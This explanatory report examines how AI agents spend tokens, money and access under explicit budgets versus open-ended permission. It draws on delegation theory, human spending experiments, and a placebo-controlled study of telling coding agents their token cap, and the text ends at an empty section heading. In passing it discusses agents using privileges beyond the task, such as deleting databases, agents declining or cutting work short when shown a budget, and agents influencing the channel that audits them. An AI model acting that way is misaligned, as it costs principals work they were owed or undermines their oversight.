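# Explicit budgets and open-ended permission when AI agents spend compute, money and access

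## What is delegated, and what counts as too much or too little

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, such as a search, a command or a purchase, and reads the result, until the task ends. The principal is the person or organisation that delegates the task and bears the cost. Delegating a task always grants the agent resources, even when the principal never mentions them. These include computing, access to files and accounts, and sometimes money. The grant may be an open-ended permission, which states no amount ("use what you need"), or an explicit budget, which states how much the agent may use on a task or in a period.

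A principal who asks an agent to check a code repository for security holes and report what it finds might add "use what you need" or "use at most 100,000 tokens". A token is the unit of text, roughly a short word or part of one, by which providers measure and bill model use. *Task budgets*, a page of developer documentation from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes such an audit with a budget of 100,000 tokens. The agent first reasons about where to start and makes a tool call, which is one use of an outside function, to run a command that checks the project's software packages for known flaws. The reasoning and the call together use 5,000 tokens, and the command's output adds 2,800. The agent then uses 4,000 on more reasoning and a second call, a text search for a risky function. The search returns 1,200 tokens of results, and the final report takes 6,000. The audit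 uses 19,000 tokens in total, leaving 81,000.

Two principals who each set a budget of 100,000 tokens may be granting quite different amounts of work, because the total depends on how tokens are counted. The software around an agent sends the whole conversation back to the model at every turn, but Anthropic counts each piece against the budget only once. In an experiment on coding agents, *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) instead charged the full context at every call, plus whatever the model generated. Under that rule, the same audit would use almost 36,000 tokens.

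The audit also requires privilege, meaning what a tool or credential allows its holder to read, change or delete. The agent must be able to read the code, but the credential that opens the repository may also let the agent rewrite or delete it, and neither version of the instruction covers those actions.

### Size, disclosure and enforcement

A principal who writes "Use at most 100,000 tokens" has settled or left open three questions: how large the limit is, whether the agent knows about it, and whether software enforces it. An enforced cap is a limit imposed by software outside the agent, whether or not the agent knows about it. An advisory budget is a limit that the agent knows about but can exceed. Disclosure means telling the agent its budget, and it comes in degrees, since the principal can state the figure once or supply a running count.

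Nabi and colleagues tested enforcing a limit separately from telling agents about it. They gave agents the same program-repair tasks and held the limit fixed. In some runs the cap was enforced but not stated, in some it was stated but not enforced, and in others it was both stated and enforced. Baseline runs had no stated or enforced cap, apart from a high safety ceiling. Another group had an enforced but unstated cap and an unrelated sentence added to the instructions, so that the researchers could distinguish the effect of mentioning a budget from the effect of adding any sentence.

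Commercial software makes the same distinction. Anthropic offers a task budget, which the model sees as a countdown and may overrun, and a separate setting that cuts off the output of a single request at a fixed length. A principal can use either alone, and they fail in different ways. A silent cap can end a run halfway through an edit because the agent didn't know to wrap up. A stated budget can reduce the work before any software intervenes. Anthropic warns that Claude may decline a coding job of several hours, cut down its scope or stop early if shown a budget of 20,000 tokens. If someone reports only that "a budget" made an agent worse, readers can't tell whether the number was too low, or whether the harm came from telling the agent about the limit or from cutting it off.

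### Tokens, money and access

Spent tokens can't be recovered, but the principal loses only what they cost. If the auditing agent needlessly rereads a file ten times, the principal loses the cost of ten readings.

Money runs out too, but a payment may also be irreversible, and it may commit the principal to a delivery or a contract. An agent with a $1,000 allowance can stay within budget while spending $400 on the wrong software licence, and the principal may be unable to undo the purchase.

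An agent does not use up a permission by exercising it. An agent with the right to delete files still has that right after using it ten thousand times, so a quantity is an awkward way to limit access. An explicit budget for access is more naturally a list of which files the agent may use, which operations it may perform, and when its permission expires. A token cap gives little protection without such a list, because a command that erases a database is only a few tokens long.

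*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) divides an agent's authority into rights over data, inferences, tools and actions, each of which can be widened or narrowed. Wider rights to act save the principal from reviewing each step, but they also raise what the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling in 1976 called residual loss. This is the value lost because the agent's decisions, even after monitoring, differ from those the principal would have made.

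### Over-use and under-use

The principal's own choice is also the standard for judging spending. Over-use is spending that a fully informed principal would not have approved, because its likely benefit did not justify it. Under-use is stopping, or refusing to start, when further spending would have been worthwhile to the principal. A fully informed principal knows the state of the work and the odds that the next step will help, but not how that step will turn out. So a search that used few resources and had a fair chance of exposing a serious flaw was worth running even if it found nothing.

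An agent over-uses access when it exercises a privilege the task doesn't require, such as using an administrator's credential where a read-only one would do. It under-uses access when it doesn't read a file that it needs and is permitted to read. Over-use and under-use can occur in the same run, as when an agent rereads one file all afternoon but skips the test that would have confirmed a suspected flaw.

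The size of the bill is poor evidence that an agent has used too much or too little. Agents are expensive to begin with. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that a coding task took an agent about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code. The study ran eight models four times each on 500 real software problems. Runs on the same problem differed by up to a factor of 30, although a model's most expensive run more typically cost about twice as much as its cheapest. Accuracy rose a little from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off, while the expensive runs contained far more repeated viewing and editing of the same files. This is good evidence of over-use across many runs, but it doesn't show that any particular run was excessive. Harder problems also cost more, and a principal who sees only the total cannot tell a hard problem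 from an agent repeating work needlessly.

How the principal words a task can also raise its cost. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) ran one model, Kimi K3, 2,700 times on five coding tasks and varied how fully the instructions described each task. Cutting a full specification down to a bare statement of what the user wanted raised cost by 29.7 percent, and by 115 percent on one task, with no credible change in the share of tasks solved. The agent is arguably not responsible for all of that increase, because part of it went on recovering information that the principal had and left out.

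Some very large bills look reasonable. Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate the software project Bun, about 500,000 lines of code, into another programming language. According to *The Rustification of Bun*, the job took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at list prices, while Sumner estimated that a small team of engineers would have needed a full year. If the new code is sound, a fully informed principal might well have approved the whole sum. It is hard to know whether the code is sound, because the agents produced over a million lines, more than one person could properly read in 11 days.

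A small bill is just as ambiguous. An audit that ends after 19,000 tokens looks economical whether the code was clean or the agent missed a vulnerability, so the invoice doesn't show whether the agent used too few.

### The best cap in Holmström's model

Economists have a precise way to think about how much to limit an agent. A principal must leave a decision to an agent who knows more but is biased in one direction. The principal cannot reward good decisions with money and can only restrict which decisions the agent may take. Bengt Holmström set up this problem in a doctoral thesis of the late 1970s and published it in 1984, according to the annotated reading list *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025). In *Benefiting from Bias*, Ball and Gao (2023) describe the trade-off in giving the agent discretion, which puts the agent's knowledge to use but also lets the agent act on its bias.

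Suppose a principal delegates many audits, each needing between 0 and 100,000 tokens, with every amount equally likely. An audit's need is the amount a fully informed principal would spend on it, and only the agent knows this amount. The agent prefers to spend 20,000 tokens more than the need. For a language model, this preference may be only a habit of overshooting. The principal's loss is the square of the gap between spending and need, so doubling the gap quadruples the loss, and a shortfall is as bad as an equal excess.

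Measured in units of 100,000 tokens, an agent with open-ended permission overshoots by 0.2 on every task, so the loss is always 0.2² = 0.04.

Under a cap of *c*, tasks that need less than *c* − 0.2 never reach the cap, and the loss on each is still 0.04. On all other tasks, the agent spends exactly *c*. Moving the cap slightly changes spending only on these tasks, so the best cap equals their average need. Their needs are spread evenly from *c* − 0.2 to 1, so the average is (*c* + 0.8)/2. Setting this equal to *c* gives *c* = 0.8, or 80,000 tokens.

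At that cap the agent overshoots by the full 20,000 on the 60 percent of tasks that need 60,000 or less, which adds 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.024 to the expected loss. On the rest it spends 80,000, which ranges from 0.2 too much to 0.2 too little and adds 2 × 0.2³/3, or about 0.0053. The total is about 0.029, roughly a quarter less than with no cap. For a lean of size *b*, up to one half, the best cap is 1 − *b* and the loss is *b*² − 4*b*³/3. This formula follows from a more general one in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009). According to Anesi and Seidmann, Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano proved in 1991 that no other set of permitted amounts does better in this setting.

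| Cap (tokens) | Expected loss | Share of tasks that need more than the cap |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.0400 | 0% |
| 100,000 | 0.0347 | 0% |
| 90,000 | 0.0310 | 10% |
| 80,000 | 0.0293 | 20% |
| 70,000 | 0.0317 | 30% |
| 60,000 | 0.0400 | 40% |
| 50,000 | 0.0563 | 50% |

The best cap leaves one task in five short of what it needs, because the principal accepts some under-use to prevent more over-use. A cap of 100,000 tokens, which never leaves a task short, achieves only half of the possible gain. A cap of 60,000 is no better than open-ended permission, and anything tighter is worse. The more the agent leans toward overspending, the lower the best cap. At a lean of 50,000 tokens or more, the best cap is 50,000, and the agent spends that amount on every task, so its knowledge of what each task needs goes unused.

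### An agent that wants too little

If the agent instead tries to use 20,000 fewer tokens than the task needs, or none when the task needs fewer than 20,000, the expected loss without any rule is about 0.035. A cap of 80,000 or more changes nothing, because the agent never tries to use more than 80,000, and a lower cap only increases the shortfall.

The remedy is to set a minimum, and by the same averaging the best one is 20,000 tokens. It binds on tasks that need up to 40,000 tokens, whose average need is 20,000, and it reduces the loss to 0.029. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) reports a similar result for a setting where one side proposes and the other can refuse. Under certain conditions, the proposer does best to name a minimally acceptable option and leave the rest open.

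This case arises in practice, since some search agents stop before finding the answer. But an agent can easily meet a minimum stated in tokens with padding. The model leaves this out by treating all spending as useful work. For the security audit, a required list of checks would come closer to what the principal wants.

### What the model leaves out

Whether a given agent tends to use too much or too little is an empirical question. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) says most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, in which case the tendency comes from training and set-up. The way the provider is paid may also affect it. In *Teaming Up with AI*, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) argue that charging per token can reward wordiness, while a flat subscription can reward lower-quality work that saves computing. As preliminary evidence, they cite a decline in the performance of Claude Code,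 Anthropic's coding agent, on complex engineering work. Its creator, Boris Cherny, attributed the decline to two changes: the model began to set its own thinking time, and the default effort setting became a medium one. This fits a tendency to use too little, but it is weak evidence of a profit motive, since a company trying only to make its product faster could have made the same changes.

The calculation also requires the principal to know how biased the agent is, which *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) considers unrealistic for AI systems. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* offers a partial answer. If large errors hurt the principal sufficiently more than small ones, a single cap for all agents remains the best form of rule, though the principal must still decide how high to set it.

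The best cap depends more than one might expect on how widely tasks vary in the tokens they need. Suppose that need has a long tail, so that a task that has already required 80,000 tokens requires another 50,000 on average, and so does one that has required 200,000. The capped tasks then fall short by the same average amount wherever the principal sets the cap, and it is best to set no cap. Bai and colleagues did find a heavy tail in what agents spend, but some of that spending comes from agents repeating themselves without progress, not from tasks that need more tokens. The model doesn't cover an agent stuck in an endless loop, because its excess has no fixed size, and almost any generous cap is better than none against that risk.

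A cap is also not always the best rule. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, showed that one unbroken range of permitted choices is best when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's, under conditions that also involve how needs are distributed. Jia (2026), in *Random Cap*, gives a case where a single range is not best. In token terms, half the tasks need 40,000 and half need 90,000, and the agent always wants 10,000 more than the task needs. If the principal permits only 40,000 or 90,000, the agent picks the right amount every time because the other is further from what it wants. No cap can match that. With several tasks at once, a shared pool may be better than separate limits. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) examines a bias so strong that a separate limit on each decision would leave the agent no discretion, and finds that one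 budget across both decisions still works. The agent cannot raise the total, but it can still use what it knows about which task needs more.

The least realistic assumption is probably that a shortfall is as bad as an equal excess. An audit that stops one step before its report may be useless, and the tokens already spent on it are then wasted. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen note that users complain of this waste when they hit usage limits. If the principal counts a shortfall four times as heavily as an excess, the best cap in the example rises from 80,000 to 90,000 tokens, and at twenty-five times as heavily it rises to 96,000. The squared gap hardly works for access, because a single deletion can do more harm than all the tokens the agent ever saved were worth.

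The model also assumes that the agent knows the need exactly, but real agents often misjudge it. Ball and Gao study an agent that must make an effort to learn the need. If the agent's bias is small, the best rule keeps a cap and also forbids choices close to the one the agent would make by guessing, which gives it a stronger reason to find out.

The calculation does not depend on whether the agent is told its cap. Spending is the smaller of what the agent would otherwise spend and what the cap allows, so an announced cap and a silent one of the same size produce the same loss. On a real audit, an agent told its limit might drop the least useful check and finish the report, or it might give up at the start. Theory can help with choosing the size of a limit, but experiments are needed to learn how disclosing it affects the agent.

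## How people spend under open-ended allowances and under fixed budgets

The delegation model assumes that the spender tends to spend too much or too little, but it doesn't explain why. Economists have measured these tendencies in people by changing who pays, what happens to unspent money and who must approve a purchase. Their findings apply to software only where software shares the cause of the human behaviour.

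### Lunch under four payment rules

In *The Inefficiency of Splitting the Bill* (2004), the economists Gneezy, Haruvy and Yafe took students from the Technion, a university in Haifa, to lunch at a popular restaurant near the campus. Each group had three men and three women, and the researchers tried not to put acquaintances together. Each student received 80 shekels, then about $20, for taking part. For ten minutes the students filled in a questionnaire about their emotions and wrote down their lunch orders. The questionnaire was meant to keep the table silent so that nobody could coordinate. The tables differed only in their written instructions about payment.

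| Payment rule | Diners | What one more shekel of food costs the diner | Average cost of a meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each diner pays for their own meal | 24 | 1 shekel | 37.3 shekels |
| Six diners split the bill evenly | 24 | 1/6 shekel; the other five pay the rest | 50.9 shekels |
| Each diner pays a sixth of their own meal | 12 | 1/6 shekel; the experimenters pay the rest | 57.4 shekels |
| The experimenters pay for everything | 12 | nothing | 82.3 shekels |

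The free lunch is the closest of these to an open-ended permission. Students who ate free ordered more than twice as much as students who paid for themselves, and eight of the twelve chose a meal that cost more than any self-paying student's. The extra food was probably worth less to them than it cost, since similar students paying full price did without it. The free diners' orders still ranged from 49 to 168 shekels, because people can eat only so much, even without an instruction to stop.

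Splitting the bill raised spending by 36 percent, even though 19 of the 24 students asked beforehand said they would prefer to pay individually.

Diners who split a bill might still order a little less for the sake of the others, and the one-sixth rule tests for this. Under that rule, a diner faces the same price as under an even split, but a bigger order costs nobody else at the table anything. Orders were 6.5 shekels higher than under the even split, a gap that chance could easily produce with only twelve diners. If the students felt any consideration for the five strangers at their table, it reduced their spending only a little.

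The same researchers got a different result in a laboratory, where students from the same university chose how many units of a product to make. Each unit cost 10. The first three brought in 18, 14 and 12, the fourth 4 and the fifth 2. A student who pays the whole cost therefore earns the most by making three units, while one who pays a sixth of it, about 1.7 a unit, earns the most by making five. Each student's production yields a surplus of 14 at three units and none at five, where revenue and cost are both 50.

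Students who paid their own costs made 3.2 units on average, and students who split the costs made only slightly more (3.4). But when each student paid a sixth of their own costs and nobody paid the rest, the average rose to 4.7, and nine of the twelve made the selfish choice of five units. So the students held back when people in the same room would pay. Gneezy and colleagues suggest that laboratory subjects may believe the experimenter is testing their fairness, or may misunderstand an unfamiliar task. Under either explanation, consideration for others seems an unreliable limit on spending, and in both experiments people spent freely when no one near them paid.

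### Unlimited paid leave

Most company data do not show employees taking far more time off when paid leave is unlimited, as they would if they behaved like students with a free lunch. HR Brew's *Do workers with unlimited PTO really take more time off?* (2023) cites 2018 figures from Namely, a maker of personnel software, showing that employees with unlimited leave took an average of 13 days a year, while those with a fixed allotment took 15. Fortune's *Unlimited PTO policy helps company performance, investors say* (2023) cites figures from the consultancy Mercer showing that more than two-thirds of companies with unlimited leave saw no change in the time staff took, and most of the others saw a fall. According to CBS News, the crowdfunding company Kickstarter dropped its unlimited leave policy in 2015 partly because staff were taking less time off.

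This evidence is weak because Namely compared different employers and Mercer relied on what companies reported about themselves. Only 7 percent of US employers offered unlimited leave in a 2024 survey described in SHRM's *Here's How Many Days Employees with Unlimited PTO Take*, and employers that choose to offer it may have heavier workloads than others.

The economist Jiayi Bao used stronger methods and found the opposite. *(how) Do Risky Perks Benefit Firms?* used randomised experiments with online workers and records from a high-tech company, and found that unlimited vacation led people to take more of it. Labour efficiency still rose. Bao's later paper, *Does Unlimited Vacation Benefit Firms?*, attributes the rise to the policy attracting more high performers and making individuals more productive. If so, a fully informed employer would have approved the extra days, so they were not over-use.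 The gains were larger where under-performers faced a stronger threat of dismissal, where managers were supportive and where teams were close.

How much leave people take also depends on where they work. Fortune's *Unlimited vacation policies can work* (2025) reports that the payroll company Deel found European employees with unlimited leave took four more days off than those with fixed leave. Deel's economist, Lauren Thomas, thinks culture matters more than the policy.

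Unlimited leave sometimes raises and sometimes lowers the number of days employees take, but the effect is never close to the doubling at the restaurant. One reason is that work can make leave hard to take, even when the employer pays for it. Marketplace's *Why unlimited vacation isn't all it seems* (2019) describes an employee who took only occasional days off in a year and a half because the deadlines were constant and nobody could fill in. Another reason is that colleagues notice who takes leave. The students wrote their orders privately and had no reason to expect to meet again, whereas someone who takes five weeks off does so in front of a manager and rivals for promotion. Dan Schawbel of the advisory firm Future Workplace told Marketplace that employees who take more days than their teammates feel they have lost ground in their careers.

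Employees also learn from a fixed allotment how much leave is acceptable. Without one, they have to guess. An American may guess low, for fear of looking uncommitted, while a European may start from the four weeks that European Union law guarantees.

Fixed leave allotments often don't limit how much time people take off. About two-thirds of the people in a Bloomberg survey reported receiving more than 20 days a year, but under 40 percent took more than 20, according to Fortune. With unlimited leave, 41 percent said they would still take no more than 20. In an Ipsos poll of 1,025 American workers, cited in Brink News' *What Kind of Perks Do Employees Really Want?*, 55 percent had left some of their days unused. In the delegation model, removing a cap that someone never reaches changes nothing. Removing a leave allotment that someone never uses up can change how much they take only because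 the number also gave them information.

None of these studies varies what a day off costs the employee. A trial now running at the travel company Trip.com comes closer by offering additional unpaid leave. According to its registration, *Extended unpaid vacation time*, the company is dividing 6,000 employees by odd and even birthdays and giving one group this option until the end of April 2027.

### Money that expires in September

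A fixed budget can also cause overuse if unspent money expires. The US government's fiscal year ends on 30 September, and agencies generally lose funds they haven't committed by then. *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (Liebman and Mahoney, 2017) describes an agency that doesn't know what it will need during the year, so it sensibly keeps a reserve for emergencies. In late September, when the reserve is about to expire, the agency spends it on anything of value, however small.

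Suppose an agency has $100,000 left in the final week of its budget year, and the best project it can buy with the money is worth $60,000 to the public. The agency gains by buying the project if the money expires, but it gains by waiting if it can keep the same $100,000 and expects to find a project worth $110,000 next year.

Liebman and Mahoney found that federal contract spending in the last week of the fiscal year was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year. That alone doesn't prove waste, because an agency could have good reasons to sign contracts in September. But large information technology projects that began at year's end also had substantially lower official quality ratings.

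The Department of Justice had special authority to carry unused money over into later technology projects, and Liebman and Mahoney found no comparable drop in the quality of its year-end projects. This is only one department, and it may differ from the others in ways unrelated to carrying money over, but the result is what their explanation predicts.

If they are right, an agency with an expiring budget spends too little early in the year and too much at the end. It turns down decent projects in March to protect its reserve, then buys poor ones in September to use the reserve up. Stuart Baumann's *Putting It Off for Later* (2019) proposes instead that officials procrastinate. The remedy depends on the cause, because letting agencies carry money over removes the reason to rush but may give procrastinators another year to delay. The Mercatus Center at George Mason University has separately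 reported year-end contract spending for each executive department and reviewed the proposed remedies.

### Limits as a sign of distrust

People may also dislike being limited at all. In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Falk and Kosfeld (2006) paired students as a principal and a worker. The worker received 120 points and decided how many to give the principal, who received two points for each one given up. Before the worker decided, the principal could impose a minimum or leave the choice free. A purely selfish worker would give nothing if left free and exactly the minimum if one was imposed. A minimum of 5 points should not have mattered to a worker who already meant to give 25.

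Many workers gave less when the principal imposed a minimum. When the principal could require at least 5 points, workers gave about 25 on average if left free and about 12 if held to the minimum. With a possible minimum of 10, the averages were 23 and 17.5. Only a minimum of 20 raised the average, from about 17 to about 25, because the extra points it forced selfish workers to give exceeded what offended workers held back. Most of the workers who reacted badly told Kosfeld and Falk that they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust.

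Later experiments found a weaker effect. In *Hidden Costs of Control* (2012), Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the tests of the two lower minimums four times with 476 people. In every repetition, some workers reduced their effort, but usually not by enough to cancel what the principal gained from the minimum. In *Legitimacy of Control* (2011), Wendelin Schnedler and Radovan Vadovic found a smaller reaction when the minimum protected something the principal already owned, or when the principal did not single out one worker.

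The hidden cost of control is therefore real but often small, and depends on how people interpret the rule. These experiments required a minimum level of effort, whereas most budgets limit spending. A spending limit with an obvious reason, such as a shared shortage of money, is probably less insulting than a demand for minimum effort.

### Procurement officers with fewer approvals

The best evidence for discretion comes from a field experiment with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, reported in *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2020). The participants were officers who buy ordinary supplies, such as stationery, for public offices. Normally, a separate monitoring office checks the paperwork before the government pays for a purchase. The researchers gave one group of officers more autonomy through a cash balance they could spend without prior approval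 and a short list limiting the documents the monitor could demand. They offered a second group a bonus for getting good value, gave a third group both, and left a fourth under the usual rules.

Autonomy alone cut the prices that officers paid by 9 percent, with no loss of quality. The effect was stronger under monitors who tended to hold up approvals until the end of the fiscal year. Bonuses had little effect overall and worked only under monitors who did not cause delays. This makes sense, since a bonus can't help an officer whose purchase is waiting for someone else's approval. Records of officers' time are consistent with this explanation. Officers with autonomy spent more time on procurement, but that time lowered prices only where the monitor had been causing delays.

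Monitors who enforce spending rules can serve themselves, just as officers with discretion can, as Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2019) point out in an earlier draft. Whether the officer or the monitor should have authority therefore depends on whose aims are closer to the organisation's. In Punjab, many monitors were evidently the bigger problem. VoxDev's *Autonomy – not rules – may be a government's best weapon* concludes that checks before purchase probably do more harm than good in many places, and that governments could combine greater autonomy with rigorous audits afterwards.

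The experiment removed some of the enforcement, but the officers' budgets stayed the same size and they still had to account for their purchases, so it is not evidence for unlimited spending. It also concerned stationery and similar goods, where the worst likely outcome of a bad purchase is a modest loss.

### Human patterns in language models

An AI agent has learned from an enormous amount of text by people who eat the lunch they expense, compete for promotion and resent rules. It could reproduce their behaviour without having their reasons. It doesn't eat lunch or compete for promotion, and there is no good evidence that it resents rules.

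Language models sometimes reproduce patterns in human economic behavior. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) began a line of research that puts models through classic economics experiments, and it includes one in which they show well-established human biases. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025), model bidders ranked auction designs in the same order as human bidders had. That comparison covers only orderings and directions, because the researchers had to reconstruct the human results from published averages.

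The sunk-cost effect carries over less well from people to language models. People tend to continue with something because they have already paid for it, even when the payment no longer matters. Gneezy and colleagues describe an early demonstration by Richard Thaler at an all-you-can-eat pizza restaurant. Customers randomly given a free lunch ate less than those who had paid $2.50, though extra slices were free for both groups. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested a language model for the effect by describing a failing project with and without a sentence about money already invested. In people, that sentence raises willingness to continue by about 35 percentage points. In the model, it changed nothing in nine of twelve versions of the test and moved the result by less than 2 points in the others.

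This is good evidence that past spending alone doesn't make that model persist, but weaker evidence about agents at work. The descriptions stated that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was cheaper, whereas an agent that has spent 80,000 tokens on a dead end has to notice that for itself. The repeated viewing and editing of files that Bai and colleagues found in expensive coding runs could come from failing to notice a dead end rather than from attachment to earlier work.

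A model's answers may also differ from its conduct. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) separates what agents say from how they allocate resources, in a test with two models and 60 tasks. The test is small, with one run for each combination and no real money, but the separation matters for budgets because asking a model whether it would waste a client's tokens reveals little about how many it will use. The paper uses motives only to describe behaviour, and does not claim that an agent feels loyalty or wants to keep its job. This seems the right way to apply findings about people to agents, by looking for the same conditions and conduct without making claims about feelings.

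### Predictions about agents

The clearest prediction comes from the free lunch: an agent with open-ended permission should over-use resources if its training rewarded finished tasks and ignored cost. Like the diner whose meal is free, the agent pays nothing for tokens or tool calls. It has no appetite, but such training can give it a reason to try another search whenever one might help. The excess should be worst on tasks with no clear finishing point, such as a broad research question, because the agent has no equivalent of feeling full. On a bug with a reliable test, it has an obvious reason to stop once the test passes. A model that learned to prefer short answers could instead tend to use too few resources.

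Agents that share one pool of tokens resemble the diners who split a bill, because each can use up tokens that another needs more. This can happen without selfishness, since an agent that can't see what the others need can't take it into account. The laboratory students held back when people in the room would pay, and an agent might too if its instructions named the person paying. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), which studies whether agents make a costly effort that mainly benefits a teammate, reviews earlier experiments and concludes that models respond to contracts, to being observed and to social framing. So the wording of an instruction could well change spending, but human studies don't show by how much.

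Unlimited leave gives no comparable reason to expect agents to under-use open-ended permission. The employees took less leave because of guilt, rivalry and work that piled up in their absence, and an agent has no career to protect. If an agent does stop too early, the more likely causes are its training or a mistaken belief that it has finished. It could also be imitating modest human behaviour, but that is a guess without measurements to support it.

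The September rush in federal spending mostly doesn't carry over to AI agents. A federal agency saves money for later needs, then spends what remains because it can't keep the money past the end of the year. An agent that ends after one task has no future budget to protect, so it gains nothing by showing that it needed the whole budget. The agency's caution earlier in the year could carry over, since it requires only uncertainty about later needs. An agent that can't forecast what a task will need may skip useful checks at the start and finish with tokens to spare. A long-lived agent whose allowance renews every month is closer to the federal case, particularly if its next allowance depends on how much of the last one it used.

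The mechanisms that shape human spending all still apply to people who hold budgets for AI tools. An employee with a monthly limit on AI use, as at Uber, may well start unnecessary jobs on the last day of the month if unused credit expires. The agent would run those jobs, but the employee would have chosen the over-use.

A worker who takes a required minimum as an insult may put in less effort, but an agent has no comparable reason to work worse under a limit. If agents do perform worse when told their budget, a principal should first suspect that the budget was too low or that the agent misread what it meant.

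The Punjab result carries over fairly well to AI agents, because it depends on information and delay. An agent in the middle of a task often knows which file it needs next, while the person approving each step may be slow or barely paying attention. Requiring approval for every harmless step should therefore cause under-use, and auditing afterwards should work better, under two conditions. First, the agent must not control the audit. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* notes that one of its results fails if an agent can influence which channel checks its work. Second, the step must be reversible or its possible harm small. An auditor who discovers a deleted database the next morning is too late to prevent the loss, so approval beforehand still makes sense for deletions and large payments.

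A stated number also gives the spender information, and this effect doesn't depend on emotion. Employees with a fixed allotment learn roughly how much leave their employer considers normal, and an agent told "use at most 100,000 tokens" learns roughly how big a job the principal has in mind. The agent may scale its plan to fit, as Anthropic warns that Claude can, or it may treat the number as a target and do needless work to reach it. Human studies can't settle which response is more common. They also don't show how a limit affects spenders who are unaware of it, because the diners, officials and workers all knew their spending rules.

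## A placebo-controlled experiment on telling coding agents their budget

An experimenter can easily test how knowing about a limit affects an agent by capping two runs at the same number of tokens and mentioning the cap in only one. Nabi and colleagues at Louisiana Tech University used 5,835 runs to test whether telling a coding agent about an enforced cap changes how many tasks it solves, how many tokens it uses, and how much its results vary when it repeats a task.

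Nabi and colleagues expected that telling agents their budget would help, because of research on human goals. In a 2002 review of 35 years of that research, the psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham found that people with a specific, difficult target reliably do better than people with an open-ended instruction, provided they can follow their own progress. By analogy, an agent that knows its budget should waste less of it and solve at least as many tasks as an agent that has the same cap but doesn't know about it. Nabi and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy is loose. Goal-setting research concerns what people try to achieve, whereas a budget limits the resources they may use.

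### Small programs with one bug

The agents repaired short Python programs. The main set of tasks came from *OctoPack*, by Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues (2023), who added a bug by hand to each of 164 correct functions. Every broken function still runs but fails at least one test. One is missing an absolute value, so it treats a large negative difference between two numbers as a small distance.

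A second, smaller set came from *QuixBugs*, by Lin, Koppel and colleagues, a collection of 40 classic algorithms, each with a bug on a single line. The programs come from a contest that gave programmers one minute to fix the bug and paid $100 for a correct fix. Nabi and colleagues used 29 of the programs. They set aside some tasks from each collection for calibration, which left 136 in the main set and 18 in the smaller one.

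In each run, the software sends the agent a buggy program, and the agent replies with a complete repaired version. The software runs that version against hidden tests and reports how many it passed, but not which inputs failed. The agent then tries again. A run ends when a version passes every test, when it reaches a limit (ten turns, 40 minutes or the token cap), or after three replies that contain no code.

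The main model was Qwen3-Coder 30B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It ran on Ollama's software, and Ollama lists it at 30 billion parameters, with 3.3 billion active at a time.

### A cap of about two attempts

Nabi and colleagues measured how many tokens a first attempt used on the calibration tasks and set caps at about one, two and four times that number. On the main set, the medium cap was 1,532 tokens. Their original method had produced caps too low for a single attempt on seven of the eleven calibration tasks in the smaller set, so they replaced it before looking at any result it would have affected.

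Before each call, the software adds up the tokens already used, the conversation it is about to resend, and a reserve of 512 tokens for the reply. If the sum exceeds the cap, it stops the run. For example, if the cap is 1,532 tokens, the instructions and buggy program take 250, and each repaired version takes 150, the first call uses 400 tokens. The second call resends those 400 tokens with perhaps 30 tokens of test results. The sum is 400 + 430 + 512 = 1,342, so the call goes ahead and brings the total used to 980. A third call would need 980 + 610 + 512 = 2,102, so the software stops the run after two attempts, with 552 tokens unused.

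### Why the experiment needed a placebo

Many test set-ups both enforce a limit and tell the agent about it. *CodeClash* (2025), a benchmark in which agents edit code over several rounds, stops each round of editing after 30 turns or $1 and reminds the agent of both limits at every step. Nabi and colleagues separated the effect of enforcing a limit from the effect of stating it. They held the cap at 1,532 tokens and changed only the instructions, so any difference between the groups must come from the instructions.

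If an agent behaves differently after being told its budget, the cause could be the added text rather than the budget itself, because language models can react to extra or altered text regardless of its meaning. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found that a model switched its answers to medical exam questions 14.9 percent of the time when they changed the patient's gender, and 14.1 percent of the time when they only reworded a sentence. In *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), a French–English vocabulary list appeared to raise a small model's scores on English tests by 2.33 points, but a list of unrelated entries raised them by 2.60.

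The same problem arises in code repair. In *Form, Not Content?*, İşcan (2026) gave small code models four attempts at each of 40 stubborn tasks. The models got 10 tasks past the visible tests with a prompt containing lessons from earlier errors, and 12 with a prompt of the same form but without the lessons. The difference is too small to favour either prompt, and İşcan does not claim that they are equivalent. But a study that tested only the first prompt might have credited the lessons for its result.

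Nabi and colleagues therefore compared two groups of agents under the same cap. One group read that the task had a total budget of 1,532 tokens, counting both input and output. The other read a sentence of similar length describing the task as "one item in a batch of automated program-repair evaluations". The three remaining groups lacked the added sentence, the cap or both. Groups without the cap had a hidden ceiling of 40,000 tokens.

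Every group attempted all 136 main tasks four times, for 544 runs per group, so no group could end up with easier tasks. The groups used the same four random seeds (the numbers that start a model's random choices), and the software rotated through the conditions one task at a time. To judge whether a difference might be due to chance, the researchers shuffled the group labels within each task 5,000 times and counted how often the shuffled data produced a gap as large as the observed one. To calculate the intervals, they resampled whole tasks, because four runs on the same bug are not independent.

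The researchers set out their questions and planned analysis in a protocol dated 5 August 2026, before collecting these results, but did not register it externally. They never fitted the regression that the protocol named as the main analysis, and instead used the fallback methods it specified.

### The cost of enforcement

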